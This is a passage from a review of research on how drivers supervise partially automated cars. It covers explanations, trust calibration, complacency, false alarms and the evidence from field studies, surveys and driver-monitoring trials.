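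All 21 people in the weaker car crashed before the briefing, and eight crashed after it. In the better car, the number who crashed fell from six or seven of the 12 people (the paper gives both figures) to five, which could easily be chance. Needless stops rose from about 0.5 to 2.7 per person in the weaker car. They fell slightly in the better car, but that could also be chance.

Khastgir and colleagues treat the extra needless stops as a drawback of combining a weak system with a lot of information. Under their own scoring, however, the stops were well worth making. They cost about 440 points per person, while the drop in crashes saved about 6,200. If p is the chance that the car would crash, and a press always comes in time, pressing the button is better when

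200p − 200(1 − p) > −10,000p, that is, when p > 200/10,400, or about 0.02.

A person who stopped the car whenever the risk was 5% would make 19 needless stops for each necessary one and still be playing the game well. On a real road, needless stops carry dangers that the game left out, such as a rear-end collision.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the briefing, because the briefed ride always came second. By then, people had already met some of these hazards and, in the weaker car, had all crashed. The unbriefed group was meant to show whether experience alone had an effect, but its members changed cars between rides, and Khastgir and colleagues report only that group's trust ratings. The rise in needless stops is also uncertain, because a crash ended the ride. Every first ride in the weaker car was therefore cut short, which left less time for needless stops.

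The trust ratings support a different conclusion from the button presses. Average trust rose from 32 to 65 out of 100 for the weaker car and from 54 to 71 for the better one. Khastgir and colleagues suggest that the briefing helped people calibrate their trust. In Lee and See's sense, the result looks more like poor calibration, because people ended up trusting the two cars almost equally although one could handle four times as many hazards as the other.

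The wording of the question may explain this, because it asked about trust in the system's ability to do what it was supposed to do "as advertised to you". After the briefing, people knew that the weaker car would often fail, and it did, so a high rating may have meant that the briefing was accurate. Someone who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the briefing made people rely on the weaker car more, when they actually stopped it more often.

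### Whether there is time to use a reason

Most crashes in the Warwick simulator happened because people pressed the button too late rather than not at all. People who know a car's limits in advance still have to recognise when those limits matter.

A spoken reason also takes time. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking rate, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" lasts nearly three seconds and "Obstacle ahead" less than one. A driver in town has about 1.4 seconds to step in, so the longer message would still be playing when that time ran out. Text on a screen avoids the wait but takes the driver's eyes off the road.

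Du and colleagues gave seven seconds' notice, which would be ample, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 97 metres in that time. A voice can announce a wide load or a police car that far ahead, but not a cyclist who is still hidden behind a parked van.

An early explanation can tell the driver that the car is about to brake for a cyclist only if the car's planner has taken the cyclist into account. If the planner has missed the cyclist, the driver hears nothing, just as on an empty road. The driver would have to notice that a message was missing, and know the system well enough to expect one. A display that constantly shows what the planner is responding to avoids this problem in principle, but only if the driver looks at it in time.

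There is little evidence on mental workload. Du and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between their drives, but their participants did not have to drive. Koo and colleagues attribute participants' dislike of the combined message to overload, but they did not measure workload and inferred this from participants' feelings. Neither result shows how much a supervisor can take in while watching a junction and deciding whether to brake.

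A supervisor is under much less time pressure if she uses the reason for one stop to decide how to approach the next street. None of these simulator or online experiments tested that use. They collected ratings after each drive or video, or scored what people did during the ride.

### Better judgement or just more trust

The case that explanations improve judgement is based on evidence that people respond to their content and accuracy, not only to how pleasant they are to hear. In Kaufman and colleagues' videos, changing "pedestrian" to "cyclist" lowered trust. In the virtual-reality rides, anxiety rose with the number of errors. People crashed less after the Warwick briefing, and CW-Net's explanations helped people predict what a car would do.

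People in these experiments noticed wrong explanations because they could see that the words didn't match the road. When they had nothing to check an explanation against, they were easily reassured. Soothing language lowered perceived risk without any evidence that the car was safer, and vague explanations made passengers feel as safe as specific ones that were nearly always right. Omeiza and colleagues also cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which placebo explanations had similar positive effects to real ones. So trust may depend mainly on how well the explanation fits the scene, and less on how well the car will cope.

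The evidence currently favours scepticism about explanations given during a drive. Nothing in these experiments suggests that people would doubt a false message that fits the scene, such as "Slowing for the cyclist" from a car whose planner did not take the cyclist into account. Briefings have better support, because people who heard one changed what they did when the car could really fail, but this evidence comes from a single small experiment with a serious flaw in its order of rides.

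### Designs that could tell the two apart

An experiment can distinguish better judgement from more trust only if it counts interventions both when the car would fail and when it would cope. The percentages below are illustrative.

| | Steps in when the car would fail | Steps in when the car would cope |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 30% |
| Explanation that only raises trust | 50% | 15% |
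| Explanation that improves judgement | 85% | 15% |

Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such choices, measures how well a person tells the two kinds of situation apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here H is the share of failures in which the person steps in, F is the share of non-failures in which the person steps in needlessly, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The values of d′ are about 1.0, 1.0 and 2.1. The explanation that only raises trust makes people step in less often whether or not the car is failing, which halves the needless interventions but also leaves more failures uncorrected. If the car never fails, researchers see only the right-hand column, in which the two explanations look identical.

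Most of the experiments had this problem.

| Experiment | Failures in the driving | What people could do | Interventions scored as right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | None | Drive, while the car braked in emergencies | No |
| Du and colleagues | None | Refuse an action, on one drive only | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Not varied | Rate a video | No |
| Kaufman and colleagues | None | Rate a video and make an imagined choice | No |
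| Omeiza and colleagues | None, only errors in the explanations | Press a button to report unease | No |
| Khastgir and colleagues | One or four of five hazards | Stop the car | Yes |

Even the Warwick results don't allow a proper calculation of d′, because Khastgir and colleagues counted needless stops but not the occasions on which people could have made one. In the weaker car, there were fewer crashes and more needless stops, as one would expect if people had simply become more cautious. Better judgement could have contributed, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

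A better experiment would vary whether the car will handle the situation independently of whether its explanation is true. Some false explanations should fit the scene, so that people can't reject them by looking at the road. One group should hear no explanation, and another should hear messages of the same length and tone with no useful information. If the second group did as well as people who heard true explanations, any benefit of those explanations would not come from their content. The order of the conditions should vary from person to person.

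The scoring should also cover what people do before the next hazard. After a stop, the researchers could let each person choose how fast to be going when they engage the automation on the next street, as the safety driver did in the CW-Net road test. A good explanation would lead people to choose a lower speed after a backup stop but not after a planned one.

Such an experiment needs enough failures to analyze, so the car fails more often than it would in ordinary driving. Someone who has seen the car fail twice in ten minutes will watch it much more closely than an owner whose car has driven well for months.

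## Experiments on complacency and expectation

Complacency usually starts with uneventful driving. When a car has driven well for months, its supervisor has less reason to watch it because failure seems unlikely, watching is tiring, and she has other things to attend to. A display of the planner's reasons can't help her if she isn't looking at it.

Researchers assess complacency using people's eye movements, their trust ratings and the automation failures they miss. These measures don't always agree. For example, a driver can keep her eyes on the road and still let the car hit something in plain view.

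### Why busy people miss failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Participants in a simplified flight simulator kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Occasionally the automation missed a fault, and the participant had to notice and correct it.

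The automation was equally reliable throughout for some participants and alternated between more and less reliable periods for others. Participants missed far more failures when reliability was constant, probably because nothing prompted them to keep checking. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute these results to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine is handling and more to those that would fail without her. In the studies they reviewed, experts as well as beginners became complacent, and simple practice did not eliminate the problem.

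The review describes automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking, as closely related to complacency. A driver makes an error of omission if she doesn't brake for a cyclist because the car hasn't reacted. She makes an error of commission if she drives on because the screen wrongly shows a clear road. According to the review, neither training nor instructions prevent this bias.

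A Level 2 driver officially has one task, which should put her in the group that caught failures efficiently, but in practice she may also be talking to a passenger or reading a message. Her car resembles the constant automation in the experiment because the same planner drives the same commute every day. The planner may handle poorly a situation that the commute rarely includes.

### How often a reliable system deserves a look

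Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. If a system rarely fails, a sensible person checks it only occasionally and will sometimes miss a failure through bad luck. To call her complacent, a researcher has to know how often she should have checked and show that she checked less often.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that each look costs c, failures occur at an average rate of λ per second, and an unnoticed failure costs k for every second it lasts. Someone who looks every T seconds discovers a failure T/2 seconds late on average, so monitoring and failures together cost

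c/T + λkT/2 per second,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/λk). If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between looks becomes ten times longer. An operator who seldom checks a reliable gauge may be doing exactly the right thing.

Driving is different because failures have a deadline. In town, a driver has about 1.4 seconds to respond when the car doesn't slow. Call this window w, and let a missed failure cost L. Someone who looks every T seconds, where T is longer than w, catches at most a fraction w/T of the failures, so the cost per second becomes

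c/T + λL(1 − w/T) = λL + (c − λLw)/T.

If λLw is greater than c, she should look at least every w seconds, which in town means almost continuously. If it is smaller, looking is not worthwhile. Under this formula, no interval between these two extremes is best. Glancing up every five seconds is a poor compromise because it catches at most 28% of the failures.

Illustrative numbers give some indication of which case applies. Suppose each look takes one second of the driver's time, which costs about half a cent at $20 an hour, and the planner misses a cyclist once in 1,000 hours. Continuous watching is then worthwhile if hitting a cyclist costs more than about $14,000. If hitting a cyclist costs $10 million, watching remains worthwhile until misses are rarer than one in about 700,000 hours. Even if only one timely look in ten prevented the collision, that threshold would still be one in about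 70,000 hours.

Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore right about many control rooms, but it does little to excuse inattention in someone supervising a car in town. Drivers also cannot learn from experience that their car is reliable enough to ignore. If a car goes H hours without a failure, the driver can only rule out failure rates above about 3/H per hour with 95% confidence. After 300 hours without a failure, the car could still fail once every 100 hours on average.

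### Drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view

In 2018 Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which drivers supervised a car that seemed reliable until it failed to avoid an obstacle. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up and analyses how the same 76 drivers responded.

Each driver sat in a Volvo on a rural test track near Gothenburg for 30 minutes. A safety driver simulated the automation by controlling the car from the back seat. The car followed another Volvo at up to 70 km/h and drove faultlessly. The other Volvo then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary obstacle, either a garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a car. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

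Drivers had some warning of the obstacle, because they could first see it from 11 seconds away as they came over a crest, before the car in front hid it again. When it reappeared, it was about 60 metres ahead, or three seconds away. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 24 metres to stop from 70 km/h, so a driver who relied on braking alone had about 1.9 seconds to apply the brakes fully.

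Ljung Aust (2020), in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, counts 21 drivers who crashed and 55 who did not, a crash rate of 28%. Tivesten and colleagues note in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) that many of those who crashed were looking at the obstacle.

The researchers had taken several steps to prevent this. They gave 16 drivers written instructions and the other 60 detailed classroom training. They told everyone to supervise continuously and warned that the car might not handle objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often received a message telling them to watch the road, then stronger reminders if they ignored it. The instructions and reminders together were not enough to prevent every crash, but because every driver had both, the experiment can't show how many more would have crashed without them.

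Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They crashed about as often as the others and responded no sooner. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points, but the results don't support the idea that holding the wheel keeps a driver ready to steer.

After the drive, 95% of those who had crashed said they had expected the car to act. Drivers also rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, on a scale from 1 to 7, and only those with high trust had crashed. This is strong evidence that some drivers saw the obstacle, understood what it was, and waited for the car to deal with it.

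The experiment doesn't fully separate wrong expectation from inattention, though. Tivesten and colleagues studied 54 of the drivers and linked later crashes to looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders during the uneventful half hour. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. Those drivers may have been looking at the obstacle at the end without having followed what happened before it appeared.

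The drivers who crashed also showed surprise later than those who didn't, which fits either explanation. A driver who expects the car to steer around the bag isn't surprised until it fails to, and a driver whose mind has wandered is slow to notice the bag.

The accounts of the drivers who hit the obstacle favour expectation as the explanation, but they gave these accounts after the crash, when they had a good reason to say they had been counting on the car. Pipkorn and colleagues also write that 74% of the drivers who avoided the obstacle had expected the car to act or were unsure whether it would. That sentence seems to be missing a "not", but if it is correct as printed, many drivers held the same expectation and still braked or steered.

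Half an hour of good driving was very weak evidence that the car could handle the obstacle. By the same 95% rule, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to six an hour. The drivers had also heard that the car might not handle objects in its lane, but they seem to have given more weight to the 30 smooth minutes than to this warning.

Whether an explanation would help depends on why the drivers crashed. If a driver isn't looking, a reminder to look may help, but a display of the planner's reasons probably won't. If she is looking but expects the car to act, a reminder is useless, but a display showing that the planner is not accounting for the obstacle could correct her expectation in time. Nobody tested such a display on these drivers. They learned about a type of hazard in training, but the display would give them information about the particular object in front of the car.

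Staring at the centre of the road was one of the habits linked to crashing, but a driver-monitoring camera that checks only whether the driver's eyes are on the road will not detect it.

### Looking in time but acting late

A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, supports the idea that drivers can see a hazard and still wait. It compared people driving manually with people supervising a Level 2 car, in events such as a pedestrian approaching from the left. Automation had one isolated effect on how soon drivers looked at the hazards, which may have been due to chance. But when the hazards became real, supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and with less time to spare before a collision, whereas most manual drivers had acted before then.

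Part of the delay is inherent in supervising, because a supervisor, unlike a manual driver, has to wait to see whether the car slows.

A silent failure comes without a warning, so the driver has no clear moment to react to. Safe-D (2021), a road-safety research programme, ran a simulator experiment on silent failures. It then modelled drivers' responses using the results and records of real crashes and near-crashes. Models based on looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer, fitted the responses better than traditional models based on reaction time.

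For an object of width W at distance d, approached at speed v, the image grows at a rate of approximately

Wv/d².

At the same distance and speed, the image of a car 1.8 metres wide grows three times as fast as that of a cyclist 0.6 metres wide seen from behind. The cyclist's image grows that fast only when she is about 58% as far away. Pipkorn and colleagues similarly found on the test track that the balloon car surprised drivers earlier than the bag did. Drivers may therefore respond particularly late to a silent failure involving a cyclist, even if they are looking straight at her.

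### Cars that brake too little or too much

The more sensitive engineers make automatic braking, the fewer hazards it misses, but the more often it brakes unnecessarily. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people drove through a simulated suburb in cars whose emergency braking either missed some hazards, worked perfectly or gave false alarms. They then faced a potentially fatal failure.

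Drivers whose cars had less sensitive automated braking were more vigilant and handled the failure better. Drivers did worse at higher levels of automation, whether the braking was too sensitive or not sensitive enough. The study describes its cars as Level 3 but required people to monitor them for failures, so under SAE's definitions the results are more relevant to Level 2.

Drivers rely less on a car that misses hazards because the misses give them a reason to keep watching. This doesn't mean a car should miss more hazards, as some illustrative figures show.

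| | Hazards the car misses | Misses the driver catches | Hazards that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car, alert driver | 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Car that misses half as many, complacent driver | 5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| Car that misses a tenth as many, complacent driver | 1% | 30% | 0.7% |

The dangerous stage is when a car is good enough that its driver relaxes but still needs supervision. A modest improvement in the car can make the car and driver together less safe if the driver stops watching. But a car that makes a tenth as many errors is safer even if its driver catches none of them, unless the driver of the original car catches more than 90% of that car's errors.

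False alarms affect what drivers do when the system acts. People who have heard many false warnings respond to the next one more slowly or not at all. This is commonly called the "cry wolf" effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz titled his 1984 book on false alarms *Cry Wolf*. Responding this way can be reasonable given people's experience, because real emergencies are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

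Suppose a car checks for an imminent collision once a second and wrongly brakes on one check in a million. It meets a real emergency once every 500 hours and brakes for 99% of them. In 500 hours it makes 1.8 million checks and about 1.8 false stops, so nearly two-thirds of its emergency stops are false. A driver who assumes that a stop is false will usually be right, but that doesn't make it safe to cancel the stop without looking.

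Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, found a related effect when a car asks its driver to take over. Thirty people in a simulator heard a voice describe upcoming events. The information was always accurate in half the conditions and accurate only 67% of the time in the other half. Drivers took over faster when the voice was always accurate. They were also more likely to obey its requests, but only with a version that gave its reasons on demand.

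However, a driver who distrusts a warning can ignore it by doing nothing, but backup braking acts by itself, so the driver has to press the accelerator to override it. Some drivers may be less willing to do that than to ignore a warning. Others may stop using the system after false stops, like the Tesla driver in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* who left it off for about a month after phantom braking on a motorway.

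False alarms and misses can both leave a driver with low trust, but only misses give her a reason to be readier to brake, so researchers can't distinguish the two cases from a single trust rating.

### How trust recovers after a failure

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that drivers watched more carefully after a failure, but that the effect quickly wore off. They put 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car for three motorway drives of about 15 minutes each. Participants could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety, and they rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times during each drive.

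The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, the car drove through heavy rain and drifted slightly towards the lane markings, and participants believed that half their payment depended on how well they drove.

| Average result | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Time spent looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Participants therefore adjusted their behavior as well as what they said. But they could all see the rain and feel the car drift, so they had clues to the danger. A supervisor gets no such clue that a planner ignores cyclists as long as the backup keeps stopping the car cleanly.

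In the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for one group and late for the other. Trust fell by 31% after the first early failure and by 35% after the first late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the early group, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it recovered fully before the end of the drive. Participants looked at the road more when the car failed, then went back to the tablet just as quickly. They watched the road no more at the end of the drive than at the beginning.

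Ebinger and colleagues regard this rapid adjustment as a sign of good calibration, because trust followed the car's performance. They suggest helping drivers recover their trust so that they keep the benefits of automation. That makes sense if the cause of the failure has gone, but these participants couldn't know whether it had. The car had swerved twice in the first ten kilometres and then drove without failing for about 11 minutes. A car that failed eight times an hour would still go 11 minutes without a failure nearly one time in four, so the full recovery of trust looks more like forgetting than calibration.

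More information about a system can reduce the fall in trust caused by poor reliability, according to research that Taylor and colleagues summarise. Whether this helps a supervisor depends on the information. If she knows that strong glare caused the failure, she can trust the car on a dull day and watch it closely in low sun. If the information only reassures her that such failures are normal, she loses a useful warning without learning when to watch the car more closely.

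### Rare failures and long habits

Experiments may underestimate complacency because laboratory cars have to fail far more often than real ones. The Swedish drivers experienced a failure after half an hour, and those in the 2025 simulator experienced two in 15 minutes. If a real planner missed a cyclist once in 1,000 hours, researchers would need about 20,000 hours of driving to observe 20 misses. That is 500 hours from each of 40 people, which is too much for any laboratory study.

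Short sessions have a similar weakness. Half an hour is long enough for a person to get bored, but too short for her to develop a habit of answering messages at a particular junction where nothing has ever gone wrong. Participants' trust at the end of a drive may also not predict their trust after a year, when they have seen the car in snow and on unfamiliar roads, and perhaps after several software updates.

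Participants also know that they are being studied, and researchers may deliberately heighten their attention further. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study that includes phantom braking, kept reminding participants of other road users to keep their attention high. This is a reasonable way to measure reactions under good conditions, but it removes much of the complacency that an ordinary driver might have during the same event.

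Other features of experiments bias the results in the opposite direction. A person on a test track, with a researcher and a safety driver in the back seat, may assume that nobody will let her get hurt, and so leave the car in control for longer than she would on a public road with a real cyclist ahead. The 28% crash rate on the Swedish track is therefore not an estimate of how many owners would crash in the same situation, but it does show that a driver can know the car's limits, look at the obstacle and still not act. This is a reason to doubt any safety plan that depends only on keeping the driver's eyes on the road.

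## Field studies and surveys of drivers using automation

In naturalistic driving research, researchers study the effects of weeks or months of familiarity with automation by fitting cameras and recorders to cars that people use for their own trips. The drivers choose when to switch the automation on, and very little goes wrong during recording. These studies are therefore good for learning where people look and what they do with their hands, but poor for learning whether they would catch a failure.

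### Four weeks with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, worked with MIT's AgeLab to lend volunteers around Boston Volvo S90s for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues found in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021) that the first ten volunteers became more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel the longer they used the system. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Reagan says drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

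In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these ten drivers as group A and added 19 more. Volvo had since updated the software twice; group B drove after the first update and group C after the second. Analysts watched video of driving on motorways and similar roads, and noted when drivers were eating, grooming, using a phone or doing anything else that occupied their hands and eyes.

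| Share of time spent on other tasks | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Group B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| Group C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B did other things less with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, perhaps because they were monitoring an unfamiliar system. By the second half of the month, they did other things more with it on than when driving manually, which is consistent with growing complacency.

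The last column is a reason for caution, however. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, some of whom spent a total of about nine minutes on other tasks, mostly activities such as eating and grooming. One or two long meals could account for much of that time.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups did such things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In groups A and B, this was true only in the last two weeks. Weighting the published percentages by hours driven gives whole-month figures of 11% with Pilot Assist and 14% without it in group A, and 11% and 12% in group B. Group C shows a clear difference, at 32% with Pilot Assist and 17% without it.

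Group C's members drove more on motorways, had newer software and had received different training, any of which could help explain why their results were so different. Groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits, while group C heard about its benefits. This fits the Warwick experiment, in which people who heard about a car's limits stopped it more often. But the trial can't separate the effect of the training from the effects of motorway driving, the software and the habits of nine individuals.

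A driver may also switch on Pilot Assist because she has already decided to eat. In that case, her plan to eat led her to use the automation, rather than the automation gradually reducing her attention. If she would have eaten anyway, Pilot Assist may even have made her safer.

Tesla owners seem to change their behaviour as soon as the automation is on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* recorded 16 owners on free-flowing motorways and found that, immediately after engaging Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, they looked down and at the centre of the dashboard more. It also found that the share of hands-free driving rose by 32%. A change that quick can't come from boredom building up during the drive, though it may be a habit formed over months of ownership.

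### Drivers who look away and still take over in time

An MIT team led by Lex Fridman reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The team examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. In every one, annotators judged from the recordings that the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. The team called this functional vigilance, meaning that drivers notice what matters and choose sensibly when to drive and when to supervise.

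Most of these drivers acted early. Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the website Slashdot, lists 90.6% of reactions as anticipatory, 4.5% as prompt and the rest as "other". This is good evidence that drivers had learned where Autopilot was weak.

But the study counted only situations in which Autopilot disengaged. Suppose a car needs watching in 100 situations. The driver is alert in 80 of them and takes over in time. In the other 20 she is looking at her phone, and the car handles the situation without her. A researcher who examines the takeovers will find 80 timely responses out of 80 and none of the 20 lapses. A lapse would have appeared in the data only if the driver had taken over late or the car had crashed, and there were no crashes.

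A later MIT paper, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, measured where drivers were looking on 290 occasions when they took over from Autopilot in non-critical motorway conditions. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, and fewer of them were related to driving. ScienceAlert reports that in one category of glances, 22% lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% with it off.

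A driver can look away for longer and still nearly always take over in time, because most long glances happen when nothing is wrong. The 2019 data covered about 112,000 miles on Autopilot, with roughly one tricky situation every 13 miles. At 60 mph that is one every 13 minutes, so a two-second glance at a random moment would overlap with the start of one about once in 400 times. Drivers can also choose quiet moments to look away. The glance results show that drivers paid less attention to the road, but not that they missed hazards, and timely takeovers do not show that they paid continuous attention.

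A tricky situation every 13 miles also reminds drivers often to watch the car. Fridman's team acknowledged that Autopilot's imperfections may have helped keep drivers vigilant. If so, the finding may not apply to a car that needs help once every few thousand miles, for the same reason that people in the flight simulator missed more failures when the automation was consistently reliable.

The choice of drivers probably helped too. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer points out that some participants drove MIT's own cars after background checks and more training than buyers normally get. Others were Tesla owners whom MIT had recruited partly through online forums. Niedermeyer argues that enthusiasts who knew about the cameras would have wanted to make Autopilot look good. He is a long-standing critic of Tesla's safety claims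 and admits that a dispute with Fridman affected his view, but his description of the sample is a good reason not to generalise from it.

### What regular users say they do

Surveys can reach drivers who would refuse a camera in the car. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 American owners in 2021. About 200 regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, which is hands-free, and about 200 each regularly used Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which both require hands on the wheel.

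| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Text at least sometimes, system on / off | 49% / 14% | 44% / 18% | 19% / 10% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes, on / off | 54% / 12% | 44% / 19% | 22% / 10% |
| Think texting is safe, on / off | 60% / 2% | 32% / 3% | 14% / 2% |
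| Have had to intervene suddenly | 25% | 48% | 23% |

Many owners have beliefs about their car that no maker of a Level 2 system would endorse. Most Super Cruise users who think texting is safe with the system on think it is dangerous with the system off, so their view comes from a belief that the car has taken over enough of the driving, not simply from recklessness. Among users who were comfortable not watching the road, nearly all those with Super Cruise were thinking of free-flowing motorways, but 43% of those with Autopilot also included slow local roads, where cyclists are common.

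Sudden interventions don't seem to have reduced this overconfidence. Autopilot users were about twice as likely as the others to have had to intervene suddenly, yet 42% were comfortable letting the car drive itself. The published figures don't show whether these were the same drivers, so those who had to intervene may have been more cautious than the rest.

The differences between systems may come from the technology, the marketing or the owners. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) mentions that Super Cruise commercials show drivers clapping along to a song and that the name Autopilot suggests an aircraft. But most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Interviewers also reached 90% of the Super Cruise users by phone, whereas two-thirds of the Autopilot users answered online, where people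 may admit more or answer less carefully.

Careless answers would explain one odd result. Ten percent of Autopilot users said they slept at least sometimes while driving with the system on, and 6% said they did so with it off. Few people could regularly sleep at the wheel of an unassisted car and survive, so some respondents must have been joking, clicking at random or thinking of brief moments of drowsiness. The small percentages in the survey therefore deserve little weight, but the large differences between driving with a system on and off are harder to dismiss.

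A system can also discourage drivers from intervening. Autopilot's lane centring switches off when the driver steers, while ProPILOT Assist stays on and lets the driver adjust the steering. Drivers used to systems that switch off this way are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in awkward situations, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024).

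### How Tesla drivers judge braking

Interviews show more clearly how drivers judge a particular stop. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched interviews with 99 users of the test version of Full Self-Driving for remarks about braking that also mentioned safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had braked as the driver wanted, which the theory of meaningful human control calls tracking the driver's reasons.

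Suryana and colleagues found that all 19 remarks about safety were favourable when the braking matched what the driver wanted, compared with only seven out of 28 when it didn't. For trust, eight out of nine remarks were favourable when the braking matched and two out of seven when it didn't. These figures probably exaggerate the connection, because the judgements about braking and those about safety or trust came from the same short passages, and someone who felt unsafe will naturally describe the braking as wrong.

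One driver trusted the car because it had stopped smoothly when the vehicle ahead braked hard, and he would have panicked. Another found it comfortable that the car stopped at traffic lights by itself. A third distrusted the car because it might "just slam on the brakes" for a pedestrian on a crossing. A fourth described the car creeping forward at a junction or setting off into too small a gap, so he had to brake himself.

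The driver who distrusted the hard stop thought the car had detected a real pedestrian but objected to how it braked. However, a planner that detects every pedestrian and brakes too hard is much safer than one that doesn't respond to them and relies on a backup system that brakes smoothly. The driver whose car had stopped well behind another vehicle couldn't tell whether the planner or the emergency braking had stopped it. Both drivers compared the stop with what a good driver would have done.

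Some drivers felt safe even when the car braked badly, because they could easily overrule it. One kept his foot over the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Another braked himself whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast, and said he had never felt unsafe. They trusted their own readiness more than the car, which is reasonable as long as they stay ready. But keeping a foot over the accelerator also makes it easy to cancel a stop for a hazard the driver hasn't seen.

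One man thought the car could probably brake faster than he could in an emergency, but he still relied on himself because somebody had to assess the situation. Suryana and colleagues classify him as lacking trust, but his trust is close to well calibrated for a Level 2 driver, because he distinguishes how fast the car reacts from how well it assesses a situation.

These drivers were far from typical. The researchers recruited them through Tesla groups on social media and by personal referral, according to *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), a longer analysis of the same interviews. Tesla had selected them to use the test software partly on the basis of their safety scores, and had warned them that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Even these drivers followed the safety rules inconsistently.

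### Driver monitoring and attention reminders

Most carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them, not by explaining what the car is doing. A torque sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, so it can miss a hand resting still on the wheel. A capacitive sensor detects touch, and a camera tracks the driver's eyes or head position. When the system classifies the driver as inattentive, it sends a reminder.

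Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe how Autopilot's reminders escalated in a 2020 Model 3, which relied on torque alone. The car first showed a small grey icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally, the alarm became continuous, and the car slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The sequence could skip steps.

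Fourteen people who had never used a system like Autopilot drove Teslas for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with it on. They received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. According to IIHS, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of the reminders but apparently weren't moving the wheel enough. Only 72 reminders escalated, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

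From the first week to the fourth, the rate of escalations fell by 64%, but this figure alone overstates how well the reminders worked. The rate of first reminders rose by 26% because drivers were increasingly looking away from the road, taking their hands off the wheel and doing other things, as video from around the reminders shows. They had learned how long they could go without paying attention before the car issued a reminder, and that nudging the wheel would stop it. As the month went on, they also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after the alert stopped.

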